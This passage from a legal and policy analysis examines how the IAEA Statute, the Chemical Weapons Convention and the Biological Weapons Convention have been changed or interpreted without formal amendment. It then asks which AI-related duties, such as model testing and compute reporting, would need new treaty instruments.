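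| Nerve agents, joint proposal | Canada, Netherlands, United States | Recommended January 2019 | Russia | 7 June 2020 |
| Nerve agents and other chemicals, Russian proposal | Russia | Rejected February 2019 | Burundi | 7 June 2020, in modified form |

Poisoning someone with a Novichok was already illegal before the agents were added to Schedule 1, because the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The addition brought them under the schedule's rules on declarations, inspections and transfers. If a state's declared Schedule 1 laboratory handles them, for example in research on protection, the state must now report that work. Kelle could not establish how many states this affects. The OPCW has since added some of the newly listed chemicals to its handbook and its database for identifying samples.

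A list also becomes outdated. In August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found in his samples a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules, whose structure combined features of several chemicals just added. Only the Convention's general ban covered it. Kelle therefore recommended that the parties reaffirm and clarify that ban at their review conference in May 2023, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

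### Identifying the users of chemical weapons, 2018

While governments were arguing about Salisbury, they were also divided over chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used there, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations to identify those responsible. It closed at the end of 2017 after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

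Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto over ordinary decisions. They called a special session of the Conference, a step that needs the support of one third of the parties. On 27 June 2018 the session voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The mandate covered cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the earlier joint body had not reported. The Conference also offered technical help to any party investigating an attack on its own territory. The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team for the Syrian cases.

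Russia, Syria and Iran were among the opponents. They argued that the Convention tasks the OPCW with establishing facts about chemical weapons, not with assigning blame, which they considered the Security Council's job. They said this new function required an amendment, and that the majority had avoided the amendment rules because any one of the 24 opponents could have blocked an amendment. Quinn reports that Laos raised the same complaint three years later, at the 2021 Conference, calling the team "outside the mandate" of the Convention and refusing to treat it as an accomplished fact.

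Supporters relied on the powers of the Conference. Article VIII instructs it to oversee the Convention's implementation and to "act in order to promote its object and purpose". They argued that it would be odd if an organisation created to end chemical warfare could confirm an attack but had to ignore evidence of who was behind it. The Verification Annex gives them some support, because it requires inspectors' reports on alleged attacks to include any information that "might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used". Supporters added that the team is not a court and cannot punish anyone.

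Neither side's case is conclusive. The rule in the Verification Annex concerns information that inspectors come across during an investigation, which is considerably narrower than a mandate for a permanent team whose main job is to find the culprit. But the decision instructed the OPCW's own staff on what to do with information they had or could obtain, which is closer to managing an organisation than to rewriting a treaty. It did not give inspectors a new right to enter anyone's territory or require other parties to change their laws.

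The decision cannot count as an agreed interpretation of the Convention under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, because 24 parties openly disagreed with it. It is valid only if the Conference had the power to make it. The losing side has no practical way to get a binding answer to that question without the majority's help, because the Conference decides whether to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion.

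### Chemicals that act on the central nervous system, 2021

The second disputed decision was about police use of chemicals. The Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", which plainly covers tear gas. It is less clear whether this also covers powerful sedatives and anaesthetics that act on the central nervous system. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped such a substance into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most from its effects.

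Governments spent years deciding how to discuss the issue. It was a major topic at the 2013 review conference under the name "incapacitants". In 2014 Australia suggested that this word was limiting the debate and proposed "CNS-acting chemicals" instead, according to CBW Events (2019), which publishes daily reports from weapons conferences.

In December 2021 the Conference adopted, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, an "understanding" that spraying these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The OPCW (2021) stressed that the decision covers only aerosolised use for law enforcement and doesn't affect other permitted uses, such as anaesthesia in hospitals.

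Opponents said the majority was narrowing a permission in Article II, which neither an ordinary vote nor an annex change can alter. The article lists law enforcement as a permitted purpose without excluding any particular group of chemicals or delivery method, and the word "including" suggests that the drafters had more than riot control in mind.

Supporters also base their answer on Article II, which permits toxic chemicals only if their "types and quantities" are consistent with the permitted purpose. Nobody can control the dose each person inhales when an aerosol fills a room, so an amount that puts one person to sleep may kill another. A method likely to kill the people police want to rescue or arrest is hard to describe as law enforcement. Supporters therefore argue that the decision applied a condition already in the text.

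The argument is strong, but the decision's legal effect is modest. South Korea's delegate told the Conference that the decision creates no obligations but identifies a "common understanding". Ten parties voted against it, so not all parties share that understanding. A government that voted no can still maintain its own reading of Article II, although it would now have to defend that reading against 85 others. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention were in a better legal position in 1996, because they agreed by consensus that their treaty forbids use.

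### Majorities in place of consensus

Both decisions were much faster than an amendment, but they left the parties more divided. In November 2018, five months after the vote on identifying attackers, Russia and China proposed that a group of experts examine how the OPCW was carrying out that decision. The Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. It also had to vote on the budget, which now included money for the new team, and approved it by 99 to 27. The review conference that followed directly, which CBW Events dates to 21 to 30 November, ended without an agreed report.

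By 2021 votes had become routine, and that year's Conference took four by roll call. One was on the understanding on sedatives. The others were on the budget, the annual report, and a Russian request for a separate vote on the report's paragraphs about the Investigation and Identification Team. Several delegations abstained on all four, citing the lack of consensus. Pakistan's ambassador said that without consensus the Conference would produce only "politicization and hollow grandstanding".

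These complaints are partly self-serving, since a consensus rule would give a veto to the governments that the OPCW was investigating. But support did fall. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. In November 2023 it adopted a decision, proposed by 48 countries (OPCW, 2023), on collective measures that included restricting chemical transfers to Syria. The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions. The decision still passed easily, though little more than a third of the parties voted for it.

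The four decisions on attribution, sedatives and Syria each received fewer than the 97 yes votes an amendment needs, so none would have passed as an amendment even without the veto.

The 2019 agreement on nerve agents came in the middle of these disputes, and Kelle calls it a "temporary island of cooperation". Some of the governments denouncing each other over Syria and Salisbury could agree on it because the Convention clearly gave the Conference the power to change the schedules. They argued about which chemicals to list without also having to argue about the Conference's authority.

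Without an amendment, a treaty's governing bodies can still change what the treaty leaves to them. In 2021, the Conference approved the OPCW's first two-year budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. This needed no amendment because the Convention, unlike the IAEA Statute, does not fix the length of the budget period.

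## Why has the Biological Weapons Convention never been amended?

On paper, the Biological Weapons Convention is easier to amend than the other two treaties. Article XI requires no vote, and no single party can stop the others from accepting a change. Yet in more than fifty years only one government, Iran's, appears to have formally proposed an amendment, in 1996. The other parties responded by declaring that the existing text already covered what Iran wanted to add, and they have settled other questions about the scope of the ban the same way. No declaration could add inspections, so the parties spent six years negotiating a separate protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001.

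### Iran's proposal to ban "use"

The ban in Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed in war. But some states had joined the Protocol with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind, and not all of them had withdrawn their reservations by 1996. A state with such a reservation that was also a party to the 1972 Convention could not lawfully have a biological weapon, but its reservation still implied that using one might sometimes be legal.

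Iran wanted to add the word "use" to Article I and to the Convention's title, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Graham Pearson (1997) reports in *The Fourth BWC Review Conference* that Iran called the omission "a major oversight" and argued that a total ban should be explicit, so that no government could decide for itself whether use was legal.

Iran's proposal surprised the other delegations when the Fourth BWC Review Conference opened in Geneva on 25 November 1996. According to the conference's *Summary Records of Plenary Meetings* (1996), Iran's delegate asked for a special agenda item, and the British president promised consultations. The conference's *Report of the Committee of the Whole* (1996) shows that the item ended up under "other matters". Iran's *A proposal* (1996), dated 28 November, was one page long.

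Article XI has no procedure for the period between proposing an amendment and accepting it, so the delegates had to work one out. The UN Office of the Legal Counsel in New York sent the conference's secretary-general a one-page letter about the proposal, *Facsimile dated 96/12/02 to the Secretary-General* (1996). But the treaty's depositaries are the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, not the UN, and the conference left the proposal with those three states.

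Many delegations thought that Article I already banned use by implication, and that earlier review conferences had made this clear. Pearson also records a worry that amending one article could lead governments to propose changes to others, which might weaken the Convention. Another worry he records is that, because an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, those that didn't accept it "would appear to condone the use of biological weapons".

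The worry about reopening the text is hard to justify in law, because Article XI already lets any party propose any amendment, and no amendment can bind a party that does not accept it. The worry about parties that did not accept the amendment was more serious. The Convention had 140 parties in January 1997. If 75 had accepted the amendment, they would have had a text that mentioned use, while the other 65 kept one that did not. A government that wanted to use biological weapons could then have argued that the old text must allow it, since otherwise nobody would have needed the new one. A failed amendment could have done similar damage. If only 40 parties had accepted it, the other 100 might have seemed unwilling to ban use.

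The conference therefore chose a declaration. The Fourth BWC Review Conference's *Final Declaration* (1996), which the parties adopted without objection on 6 December, reaffirmed that any use of biological agents or toxins without a peaceful purpose "is effectively a violation of Article I". It also called reservations about retaliation totally incompatible with the ban on possessing the weapons. This gave Iran most of the substance of its proposal within two weeks, without ratification by any parliament.

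The declaration left the amendment undecided. It noted that the depositaries were notifying all parties of the proposal and encouraged governments to tell them whether the Convention needed amending. If a majority of the parties asked for a conference to decide the matter, the depositaries were to call one. A majority was then 71 parties, and only 77 had come to the review conference. Iran could legally have skipped this step and asked governments directly to accept its wording. But few governments had a reason to take an amendment through parliament after declaring that using biological weapons was already illegal.

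The declaration also made amendments in general less likely by advising parties to apply Article XI "in such a way as not to affect the universality of the Convention". Article XI expressly allows an amendment to bind some parties and not others, but the natural reading of this advice is that parties should avoid such amendments. An amendment that followed the advice would need nearly every party to accept it.

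The review conferences of 2006 and 2011 again noted Iran's proposal and invited views on it. No conference has met to decide on it, and no other state seems to have formally proposed an amendment.

### Agreed readings of an open-ended ban

The 1996 statement on use is an "additional understanding", an agreed reading of the Convention that a review conference records without changing the text. Pearson's *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, written for the 2001 delegates, shows how these understandings have kept up with biology. The first review conference, in 1980, said only that Article I had proved comprehensive enough to cover recent scientific developments. In 1986 the parties named genetic engineering and biotechnology, and stated that the ban covers synthetic versions of natural toxins. In 1996 they added molecular biology, applications of genome research, and the components of agents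 and toxins. Pearson explains in a 1997 account that the reference to genome research ruled out weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups.

The parties could do all this without an amendment because Article I defines the ban by purpose. It covers any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin, of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. If someone designs a new virus next year, the ban will cover it as soon as they make it for a hostile purpose. The Convention also has no lists to keep current, unlike the schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which removes one of the most common reasons for changing a treaty.

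An additional understanding can have legal weight if it counts as a later agreement on interpretation under the Vienna Convention. The 1996 statement on use has a good claim to be one, because the conference adopted it by consensus with Iran taking part. The main doubt is that 63 of the 140 parties were absent, but later review conferences repeated the statement, and no party appears to have disputed it.

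Such a reading cannot add much to the treaty's text. Pearson points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to destroy the factories that made their weapons, while the 1972 Convention mentions agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery but not factories. He suggested that the 2001 conference affirm that parties had destroyed their former weapons facilities or converted them irreversibly to peaceful use. Such a statement might have embarrassed a government that still had a weapons factory, but it probably would not have required the government to demolish it.

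### Yearly reports

Review conferences have also created commitments outside the convention's text. For example, in 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year. In 1991 they widened these exchanges, called confidence-building measures, to cover national laws, among other things. Pearson describes the measures as "politically binding", which means that a government that sends no report breaks a promise to the other parties but does not violate international law.

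Many governments have broken the promise. The 1996 declaration acknowledged that not all of them had taken part and that some reports were late or incomplete. Pearson adds that some of the information was inaccurate, "which hardly contributes to building confidence". The Convention's small support unit cannot check the information governments submit.

The exchange started quickly and needed no ratification, but it relies on governments to report honestly about themselves. In early 1992, more than five years after the parties had agreed to the exchange, Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, had run an illegal biological weapons programme. According to Pearson's 1997 account, the programme continued until March 1992.

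Changing the reports has been almost as hard as changing the treaty. At the 1996 conference Nigeria and Slovakia wanted to improve them, while Australia thought any revision should wait until the parties had negotiated a protocol. An attempt just to clarify what the existing measures required also failed. In August 2026 Russia was still pressing the parties to consider its proposal that states report on their military laboratories abroad.

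### Inspections by protocol, 1991 to 2001

In 1991, just after the Gulf War, the third review conference asked government experts to study whether the Convention could have a verification system. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. They found that declarations by states and on-site inspections were the measures most often worth combining with others. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument.

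The Ad Hoc Group began work in 1995 and had spent only eight weeks on substantive negotiation by the 1996 review conference. It then moved to a single draft, with the wording that delegations disputed in square brackets. Its *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) includes proposed rules on declarations, investigations, confidentiality and a permanent organisation, and some of its definitions are almost entirely in brackets.

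A protocol was supposed to add procedures to the Convention without changing the ban, but the draft definitions made that difficult. A footnote in the 1999 report records the view that defining any term in Article I would amend the Convention "outside the legal provisions of Article XI", which the Group's mandate did not allow. Others replied that a verification system needed definitions, and that these would not amend the Convention.

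The dispute mattered in practice because Article I bans weapons and equipment designed to use biological agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". One proposed definition limited hostile purposes to use by a state, so the ban might not have covered equipment that a government built for a terrorist group. A bracketed heading in the draft partly addressed this by confining some of the definitions to "the purposes of this protocol". But a government that passed its inspections under a narrow definition could still have claimed to comply with the whole Convention.

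An open-ended ban is easy to keep up to date but hard to verify, because inspectors need to know what they are looking for. "No peaceful justification" works as a legal test, but a company cannot tell from it which of its fermenters to declare.

Pearson agreed that some of the disputed wording would have changed the scope of the Convention and exceeded the Group's mandate. He recommended leaving the meaning of "hostile purposes" to the 2001 review conference, which could settle it by an additional understanding. Such an understanding could settle a matter too sensitive for a protocol, even though parliaments would ratify only the protocol, because all parties would adopt it by consensus. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so defining the term there could have left the same words in Article I with two meanings.

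At the end of March 2001 the Group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and let officials visit them. It would also have allowed investigations of suspected violations and created an organisation to run the system. Pearson, writing around that time, expected the Group to resolve the remaining issues within a few months.

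On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He said the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and could expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and companies through its visits and declarations. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of sensitive biological goods.

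The technical objection has some force. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, a small stock of a living agent can quickly grow into a large one, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. But the case for the protocol was stronger against large programmes, such as the Soviet one, which the British delegate called "massive" at the 1996 conference. Under the protocol, a government would also have had to keep a programme of that size out of its declarations and away from visitors. This would have made the programme harder to conceal, even if no single visit was likely to find it.

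The Group stopped work soon afterwards. The other governments could legally have finished the protocol without the United States, but they would have needed another forum because the Group had to adopt its report by consensus. The protocol would also not have covered the country with the largest biotechnology industry. That December the United States proposed ending the Group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year without agreement.

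In December 2025, Iran's ambassador said that the United States had obstructed the protocol's adoption in 2001 and that voluntary measures cannot replace verification (Bahreini, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali Bahreini before the 2025 Meeting*). American opposition was decisive, but other governments, including China and Iran, also had reservations about the chairman's text, so consensus might have been out of reach anyway.

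### The Working Group since 2022

The parties did not seriously return to verification until the ninth review conference, in 2022. The conference created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the Convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The Group's mandate covers seven topics, among them compliance, yearly reports and help for developing countries. The conference also asked the Group to design two new bodies, one to review advances in science and one to organise cooperation between the parties.

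The review conference had encouraged the Working Group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group missed that date, so its chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, called an extra session for February 2026. The reports of CBW Events show how slowly the text has advanced. Its editor, Richard Guthrie, describes a draft in which green marks wording that delegations have formally accepted and yellow marks wording accepted only in informal talks. Even the green wording is provisional, and if the parties cannot agree on the whole report, none of them is committed to any part of it.

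In February the delegations argued about whether to keep the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the parties had chosen that wording in 2022 to avoid prejudging the outcome. Some delegations objected to the word "possible" because they believed only legally binding verification can be effective. Others thought binding rules should form the core of a system but voluntary measures could support them. A Dutch diplomat consulted both sides and concluded that the chairman's original paragraph was still the best basis for further work.

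The delegations also disagreed about what a future system should verify. The United States wanted to focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require parties to get rid of any they have. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, which requires parties to share biological technology for peaceful purposes. For those governments, verification would also mean checking whether richer states were refusing exports without good reason.

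The February session ended with a procedural report and what CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) calls "modest progress". On the second-to-last day, Russia suggested that the delegations were only giving the text a first reading, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). Work had been under way for more than three years by then, and the chairman firmly rejected the suggestion.

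The delegations made more progress in August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of that session they had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5 per cent of the text. The United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding". A new compromise on what future verification talks should cover used language from Article I, and almost all of that passage turned green. But the session adopted only another procedural report.

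The percentage is a poor measure of how close the parties are to inspections. The draft would recommend that the tenth review conference set up another working group, open to all parties, to discuss compliance and verification. The delegations broadly agree on this step. The draft would not create a verification system or amend the Convention. If the new group takes a full five-year cycle, it will report to the eleventh review conference, due in 2032, and governments will still have to negotiate and ratify whatever it proposes.

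The Working Group's tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the delegates to reach consensus that week. The parties' annual meeting, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is due to choose dates for the tenth review conference in 2027. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder whether to take the work to another forum, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice.

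### An agency first, inspections later

Kazakhstan has proposed creating an organisation without waiting for agreement on what it should verify. Its *Possible elements of a Draft Statute of an International Agency* (2024) describes an International Agency for Biological Security with a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat, much like the OPCW. The Agency would take over the yearly reports, run a fund for technical cooperation, host scientific advisers and help states that come under biological attack.

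The statute would be a new treaty, open only to parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would enter into force after 65 ratifications, the number the Chemical Weapons Convention needed, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. A third of the parties could therefore create the Agency, whereas an amendment under Article XI would need 95 acceptances. However, the Agency would have authority only over its members.

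Under the draft, the Agency would verify compliance on the basis of a "Verification Annex to the Convention", which the parties would still have to adopt. Until they did, the secretariat could only plan and prepare. The draft does not answer the hardest question, which is how the parties would attach an annex to a treaty that has none. If the annex became part of the Convention and obliged parties to admit inspectors, it would look very much like an amendment, and Article XI would apply. If it were a separate agreement, it would in effect be the protocol that the parties failed to conclude in 2001.

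The Agency's own statute would also be extremely hard to change. Kazakhstan copied much of the Chemical Weapons Convention's amendment procedure, including the special conference that a third of the members can call. But an amendment would enter into force only after every member had ratified it, a rule that convention's drafters had rejected as unworkable. With 65 members, one parliament that never voted could block a change that the other 64 members had ratified.

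### Consensus where Article XI requires none

Article XI lets a majority of the parties amend the Convention for themselves. But in the meetings where governments negotiate, a single objection can stop a proposal, and states have used objections to block proposals much smaller than an amendment.

At the 1996 review conference, according to Pearson, four Western governments accused Iraq and the former Soviet Union of having broken the Convention. Iraq and Russia had both openly acknowledged the programmes, but neither wanted the final declaration to mention them. The United States proposed mild wording noting the work of the UN inspectors in Iraq and a decree in which the Russian president had promised compliance. The final declaration left out even this wording. It named neither country and said that parties should treat non-compliance "without selectivity or discrimination".

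The same conference could not agree on a 1998 deadline for the Ad Hoc Group. The European Union, the United States and several others wanted the deadline, but Russia, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Bangladesh and others argued against it. The Group was still negotiating when a new American administration took office in January 2001.

In August 2026 only the United States did not join a consensus on how the new scientific body should consider geography and gender when choosing its experts. It also objected to letting donors other than states parties, such as the European Union, pay into a planned fund for technical cooperation. Every other delegation that spoke in the plenary wanted a wider pool of donors. On most other matters, the objections in recent sessions had come from Iran and Russia.

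None of these governments could have blocked an amendment under Article XI. If 95 parties accepted an amendment on verification, it would enter into force among them even if Washington, Moscow and Tehran objected. Supporters have not tried this, probably in part because the objectors, whose participation they most want, would be likely to stay outside. Seeking consensus instead means bargaining with these governments and possibly ending up with nothing.

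Giving up consensus would also weaken agreed statements of what the Convention means, the tool that the parties have used most successfully. The 1996 statement that Article I bans use carries legal weight because no government at the conference objected to it. If a majority had outvoted Iran, the statement would have recorded only what most parties believed the Convention meant, and Iran could have cited the vote as proof that the text needed amending.

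## Which duties concerning AI would need an amendment?

Both weapons conventions already ban using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, so states need no amendment for that. A duty to report large computing clusters, or to admit inspectors to AI companies, would need one because none of the three treaties deals with computers. It is less clear whether a duty to test AI models for dangerous knowledge before their release would need an amendment. That depends on how broadly one interprets language that diplomats wrote with laboratories and factories in mind.

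States can take on a new duty in a protocol or a new treaty, so a gap in an existing treaty does not by itself make an amendment necessary. They need an amendment to give an existing organisation work outside its present subject or, at the IAEA and under the Chemical Weapons Convention, to bind members that would not join a separate treaty.

### Weapons defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of substances. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a waterworks can legally hold chlorine to treat water, but putting that chlorine in a bomb makes it a chemical weapon.

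Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies nearly the same test, with an exception for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It covers microbial or other biological agents, "or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". It is slightly unclear whether the phrase about origin applies to microbes as well as toxins, but review conferences have declared that the ban covers both natural and artificial agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention is clearer, because its definition of a toxic chemical includes all such chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

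Both bans therefore cover a poison or pathogen designed with AI for a hostile purpose, even if nobody has seen it before. A recent case shows how the criterion works for a substance on none of the schedules. In February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced their conclusion that Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison two years earlier, was killed by epibatidine. This toxin comes from a Central and South American frog, and chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s in painkiller research. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), it is more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The Director-General replied to the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whether it came from a frog or a laboratory. He added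 that the Biological Weapons Convention might also apply. If a poison's origin makes no difference, it also makes no difference whether software suggested its structure.

It is harder to say when an AI-assisted design first breaks either treaty. Both ban developing weapons as well as producing them, so a government can violate them before it produces anything. But neither defines "develop", and a molecule in a computer file is not yet a toxic chemical. A government that used AI to search for a new nerve agent, intending to make it, would be developing a chemical weapon on most readings. If it ran the search but did nothing with the results, lawyers could disagree about whether that was development.

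Purpose matters at this early stage too. The OPCW expert group report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues. They changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical warfare agents. The researchers published the experiment as a warning, which is a peaceful purpose. A weapons programme could run the same search, and its intention would make the legal difference.

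The model itself is not a weapon under either convention. Both also ban some equipment, but only equipment for using the agents, such as munitions and sprayers, not tools for designing them. A government that lent a model to another country's weapons programme would still break both treaties' rules against assisting such work, which are broad enough to include help of any kind. Those rules do not obviously cover a company that releases a general-purpose model which a stranger later misuses.

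Banning a new chemical also does not open the sites that make it to routine inspection, because routine reporting and inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention depend largely on its schedules of listed chemicals. The OPCW experts noted that thousands of chemicals related to known nerve agents may be missing from the schedules, and that AI can suggest ways of making nerve agents from ingredients that nobody has to declare. They recommended that the OPCW use the same tools to find such "blind spots" first. The parties could then add the chemicals to the schedules through an annex change.

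### The IAEA and atomic energy

The IAEA Statute covers AI only where it is used in connection with atomic energy, and it contains no ban to which a general purpose criterion could apply. If a power company uses AI software to manage a reactor's cooling system, the Agency can write a safety standard for such software, because the Statute lets it adopt standards to protect health and property. The Agency can also use AI to sort images from the cameras it installs in nuclear plants. It could build its own computing centre for that work, since Article III lets it acquire facilities "useful in carrying out its authorized functions".

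If a data centre buys its electricity from a nuclear plant, the Agency can check the reactor's fuel under the country's safeguards agreement, but its functions do not extend to what the computers are calculating. Nor do they cover models that help people write malicious software or design pathogens. Even the General Conference, which includes all members, may discuss only matters "within the scope of this Statute".

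A little-discussed paragraph in Article III requires the Agency, "[i]n carrying out its functions", to act in conformity with United Nations policies on "safeguarded worldwide disarmament" and with international agreements made under those policies. The paragraph governs how the Agency does its existing work and gives it no new functions. A UN disarmament policy that included AI would therefore not widen the Agency's role under this paragraph, although supporters of a wider role might argue that the Agency would have to follow the policy.

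AI systems that could help a country build nuclear weapons are closer to the Agency's subject. Safeguards mainly follow nuclear material, but the additional protocols also cover research on the nuclear fuel cycle. A state with such a protocol would have to declare a project to develop a new enrichment process, whether or not the engineers used AI. The requirement does not extend to theoretical or basic research, so it would not normally apply to a general-purpose model that can answer advanced questions about nuclear physics.

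### Five duties under three treaties

The table shows the lightest instrument that would make each of five possible AI duties legally binding, meaning the one that needs the fewest new consents from governments. Where a duty mentions chemical plants or weapons, the IAEA column covers the nuclear equivalent and the last column covers the biological one. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about the entries marked "disputed".

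| AI duty | IAEA Statute | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI-assisted weapons work a crime | Separate treaty or Security Council resolution, because the Statute does not deal with criminal law | Nothing new: Article VII already requires criminal laws against banned activities | Nothing new: Article IV already requires states to prohibit and prevent weapons work |
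| Report AI tools used in declared plants | Existing safeguards agreements, if the tool affects how a plant handles nuclear material; otherwise new agreements, state by state. Disputed | Annex change adding an item to declarations. Disputed: it may not be "technical" | Protocol or amendment, because the Convention requires no declarations |
| Test AI models for weapons-related knowledge before release | Separate treaty, because safeguards do not cover general knowledge | Agreed reading of the duty to "ensure" that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes. Disputed | Additional understanding that "prevent" in Article IV includes testing. Disputed |
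| Report large computing clusters | Separate treaty; amendment if the IAEA is to check the reports. Disputed: a treaty might count as an "arrangement" under Article III | Protocol or amendment. Disputed: Article VI mentions "other facilities" | Protocol or amendment |
| Admit inspectors to AI developers | Separate treaty; amendment if the inspectors are to come from the IAEA. Disputed on the same ground | Nothing new for a challenge inspection; protocol or amendment for routine visits. Disputed for routine visits | Protocol or amendment, and a new inspectorate |

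Criminal law is the easiest case because the offence is making the weapon, whatever tools the offender uses. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply its criminal law to banned activities on its territory and by its nationals abroad. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention criminal penalties, but a state could hardly "prohibit and prevent" private weapons work without them. For nuclear weapons, Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 already does much of what a new treaty would do, because it obliges all states to have laws against private groups making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A country whose law bans only a fixed list of chemicals has a gap that AI could make more dangerous, but it can close the gap by amending its own law.

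Reporting AI tools in chemical plants would be a fairly small addition to the parties' annual declarations. Sponsors of an annex change could say it adds one line to a form. Opponents could answer that the line would force companies to reveal how they design products, and that governments would have to pass new laws to collect the information. The earlier changes to the Verification Annex, for saxitoxin and for Libya, loosened rules, so they are weak precedents for a change that adds a burden. Still, two thirds of those voting could settle the question, and the sponsors have a good case if the form covers only software that runs the plant.

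A duty of that kind might miss the tools that matter most. The OPCW experts describe "cloud laboratories", where a customer sends instructions online and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. A RAND study that they cite identified 15 organisations that run them. The customer may design a molecule in one country and have it made in another without touching a chemical or buying any equipment. Neither the designer's office nor the provider's laboratory has to be a declared plant, so a question on the existing form would not cover them. The parties could change the annex to require declarations from cloud laboratories that make toxic chemicals. This would fit the Convention better than a duty on AI software in general, because such laboratories handle the chemicals themselves.

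Whether the treaties already require governments to test models before release is a harder question of interpretation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must adopt "the necessary measures to ensure" that people on its territory develop toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention requires "any necessary measures" to prevent the development of biological weapons. If a company is about to publish a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a lawyer could argue that a government that does not check the model first has not taken the necessary measures.

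The opposing lawyer would reply that both treaties leave the choice of measures to each government, and that neither has ever obliged states to examine textbooks or university courses for dangerous knowledge. This is the better reading of the current texts, but the parties could agree on a broader one. If a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention declared by consensus that preventing weapons work includes testing powerful models, that declaration would count in later interpretation, much as the 1996 statement on "use" does. It could hardly also specify which models to test, what score counts as dangerous, and who may see the results. Rules that precise would be new obligations, which states would have to accept in a protocol or an amendment.

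Governments can also require tests under national law, without a treaty. The OPCW experts discuss a milder version, in which companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis would check who their users are, block requests for especially hazardous chemicals, and run "red-flag" tests before release to see whether a model could seriously help a weapons maker. Many of these ideas come from work on biological design tools. The experts proposed that the OPCW keep a list of vendors and encourage them to take these precautions, but this would create no legal duty.

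A lawyer could stretch the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention to cover large computing clusters, even though they seem to have nothing to do with it. Article VI subjects three things to verification: the scheduled chemicals, facilities related to them, and "other facilities as specified in the Verification Annex". The third category currently consists of plants that make substantial amounts of certain unscheduled organic chemicals. On a literal reading, the parties could add computing clusters by changing the annex, and the change would bind every party without ratification. The same article requires states to give inspectors access to facilities "as required in the Verification Annex", so the argument would extend to the offices of AI developers.

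The literal reading is weak. Article VI concerns what states do with toxic chemicals, and it requires verification to avoid "undue intrusion" into their peaceful chemical activities. Most large clusters are never used for chemistry. A new worldwide reporting system for computers would also be hard to describe as a matter "of an administrative or technical nature". A cluster that controls an automated chemical laboratory is a better candidate, but only because of the laboratory.

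Reporting every large cluster would also be a clumsy way to look for weapons work. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that people trying to control biological weapons once even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow pathogens. Clusters pose the same problem on a larger scale. A government might have good reasons to track them, such as the general risks of very capable AI, but those reasons have little to do with chemical or biological weapons, so the two conventions would be an odd place to act on them.

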